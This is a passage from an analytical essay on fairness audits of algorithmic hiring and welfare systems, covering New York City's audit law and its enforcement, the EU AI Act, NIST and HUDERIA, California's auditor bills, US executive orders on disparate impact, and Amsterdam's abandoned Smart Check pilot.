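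The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies how to calculate impact ratios and requires auditors to do so separately by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations such as Hispanic women. The categories come from reports that employers file with the EEOC. They separate Pacific Islanders from Asians, which the EEOC's older guidelines do not, but leave out caste, religion, disability and age. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

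If the software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

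An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's own worked example, only one of the 14 combined categories, Native American women, has a ratio below 0.80. Their ratio is 0.789, but the auditor could omit it because they make up 0.7% of the applicants. The software selected 7 of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, which is a good statistical reason for the exemption. However, the exemption means that the smallest groups may never get a ratio. The auditor must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for an omitted category, so a careful reader can work out the ratio.

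The rule defines an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the software, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The rule does not require any knowledge of discrimination or any contact with applicants.

### What the published audits contain

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded in the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Their search and a follow-up survey of employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

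The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law's definition, which depends on how much weight employers say they give the software. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

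Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. The published audits may be the favourable ones, because an employer might reasonably fear that a low ratio would help someone sue and consider the city's fine the smaller risk.

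In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. This share can be high even when few ratios are low, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and the low ones can be spread over many audits.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83% of the published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 600 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the ratio would be 0.72. If it selected all 50 instead, the ratio would be 1.12. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could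 have been below 0.80. This worst case is improbable, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the applicants whose race and sex were known, the figure would be 28%.

The rule allows invented test data when an employer has too few real records. At least one auditor used scores from a random number generator, so those audits revealed nothing about the software. The rule also lets employers pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool, even for different kinds of job. In Bommasani and colleagues' study, this kind of pooling hid adverse impact in individual positions.

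### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the responsible department. The city had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

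Enforcement may become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

Most of these failures had nothing to do with sociocultural knowledge. Officials missed errors they could have found with a checklist, and employers decided for themselves whether the law applied. A law that required consultation would also fail if employers could opt out of it. One advantage of the fixed formula was that the Comptroller could check the city's work against it. An official would find it harder to show that a company had consulted the wrong people or misunderstood what they said.

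### The EU AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment", which covers discrimination and other threats to people's rights. The organisation using the system must identify "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and describe the specific risks of harm to them. It must also plan how people will oversee the system and what to do if the harm occurs.

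The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the full provision. The duty does not apply to ordinary private employers that use hiring tools, although the Act treats hiring software as high-risk and imposes other duties. So the tools that New York regulates are mostly exempt from this assessment.

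Naming the affected groups requires sociocultural knowledge that applying New York's formula does not. An insurer that prices life cover by scanning faces, as Zurich does with Azul, would probably have to do an assessment. It might list women, older people and ethnic minorities but overlook people with Down syndrome, whom Eticas included in its audit. The insurer has to send its results to a regulator, but the regulator would also need to know which groups the list had left out.

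Consultation could help, but the Act only recommends it. Recital 96, an explanatory passage that creates no duties, suggests that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu want the EU to make participation compulsory for important public uses. The European Parliament proposed something similar in 2023, but the final Act left it out. The proposal would have required all but smaller organisations to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality authorities six weeks to respond.

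The assessment was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it days before the deadline. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the part of the Act that includes Article 27. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay covers organisations that develop or use high-risk systems and will give the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards.

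The same amendments may make statistical audits easier. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and religion, so an auditor may not be able to calculate a group's selection rate. The amendments extend the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Outsiders will still find it hard to check an organisation's work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* points out that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society groups no right to a system's data. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. A group such as Eticas could therefore find it harder to examine a welfare system than a university would find it to study a social network.

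### The NIST framework and HUDERIA

NIST's voluntary framework, published in 2023, describes AI systems as "inherently sociotechnical in nature", meaning that society and human behaviour affect how they work. It recommends that organisations document what a system is for, consult people outside the development team and decide whether to use AI at all. The list of people to consult includes affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company comfortable with the risk can skip the consultation and still follow the framework.

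The playbook that accompanies the framework recommends involving "personnel with expertise in participatory practices" to mediate between engineers and the public. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief by Oduro and Kneese from the research institute Data & Society, builds on this by calling for US agencies to hire social scientists and humanities scholars without also requiring technical skills, and to make suppliers study how their systems work in society. This would bring in people who have studied discrimination, though not necessarily anyone who has experienced it. That would concern Dror less than Walter and Mossner, who think some knowledge of oppression depends on having lived with it.

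HUDERIA goes furthest towards making consultation part of the assessment. The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024. It has four parts:

1. Analyse the system's context, to find out where it could threaten rights and whether a full assessment is worthwhile.
2. Identify the people it could affect and involve them.
3. Assess how serious and likely the harms are.
4. Plan how to prevent or repair them.

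In the second part, the assessors also carry out a "positionality reflection", in which they consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice and whose views are missing from the team. For example, assessors of a matchmaking service might realise that none of them has ever had to consider caste when choosing a partner. Of the requirements in the four frameworks, this comes closest to testing what an auditor knows. But it relies on people to recognise their own ignorance, which the white feminists Ortega describes did not do even though they had read widely.

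Governments and companies can use HUDERIA, adapt it or ignore it, but the treaty it supports, on AI and human rights, binds the countries that ratify it. The treaty requires these countries to have ways of managing AI risks that take account of the views of people whose rights a system may affect, but again only "where appropriate".

### California's auditor bills

California is focusing on auditors through two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, which are central to its effort to create independent oversight of AI systems in workplaces, according to *California creates independent AI auditors* (Belsky, 2026).

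The version of AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and describe the kinds of audit they carry out. It would also have let the public report misconduct and limited auditors' ties to the companies they examined. SB 813, as introduced that year, concerned private organisations that would certify AI models, mainly against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither version required auditors to know anything about discrimination or about a particular community.

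Such rules could reveal that an auditor has worked for the company being audited, but not that the auditor knows nothing about caste. An exam on every community would be impractical, and requiring a relevant degree for a licence would exclude people whose knowledge comes from experience. It would be easier to ask auditors to state in a public register, for each audit, which groups they considered and who from those groups checked the conclusions.

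### The US executive orders

The federal government has meanwhile opposed some of the ideas behind fairness audits. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In the order, the administration argues that employers who can be sued over unequal outcomes will protect themselves by taking race into account, which it considers unfair to individuals and unconstitutional.

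Fairness audits offer some support for this concern. Wright and colleagues note that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for the four-fifths threshold. A developer could reach it by removing a criterion unrelated to the job, but could also adjust the model until it meets the threshold, whether or not it then chooses better employees.

Civil rights groups reply that much discrimination would be impossible to prove without disparate-impact law. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for better-paid jobs. The requirements kept out many Black workers and did not predict job performance. Critics of the order add that intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the selection. The health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, did not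 use race. Disparate-impact law does not demand equal outcomes, since employers can defend job-related requirements.

A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. These were real errors, and an auditor who checked only whether the images showed diverse people might have approved them.

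Critics object that "neutral" has no agreed meaning and that companies may stop testing for bias for fear of losing contracts. To apply the order, an agency would also have to decide who judges whether an answer about slavery or immigration is neutral. People with different politics and histories are likely to disagree, much as the teachers in Hawai'i did about the pineapple puzzle.

The orders have changed what federal agencies do more than what the law requires. In September 2025 the EEOC decided to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact, and in December the White House budget office told agencies to include the neutrality principles in contracts for language models. The following June, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute by order, so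 workers can still sue. Neither order forbids private companies from auditing their own products.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam gave affected people a formal role in judging Smart Check, software meant to pick out welfare applications to investigate for fraud or error, before using it. The city had reason to be careful because Rotterdam had used a welfare fraud system that was biased against immigrants, an example *Addressing the regulatory gap* also cites. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the Amsterdam project in a joint investigation in 2025.

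The developers chose a type of model whose workings they could inspect, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and people who speak for them. The council opposed the project. Members feared that the software would discriminate, and objected to a system based on suspicion of people who had asked for help. The council had no veto, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

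The first tests, on past cases, supported the fear of discrimination. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even though it had no information about nationality. The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and the gap shrank. But when the city tried the model on new applications for three months in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often than others, and it did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city abandoned the project that November.

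The council's members had anticipated the first bias, but probably nobody would have predicted the second from experience, because it ran in the opposite direction. The city needed the pilot to find it. The council's other objection was that the model would treat applicants as suspects. The pilot could not resolve this objection, because it would have applied even to a model with equal error rates. The city had listened to the objection and proceeded anyway, and it changed its mind because of the test results.
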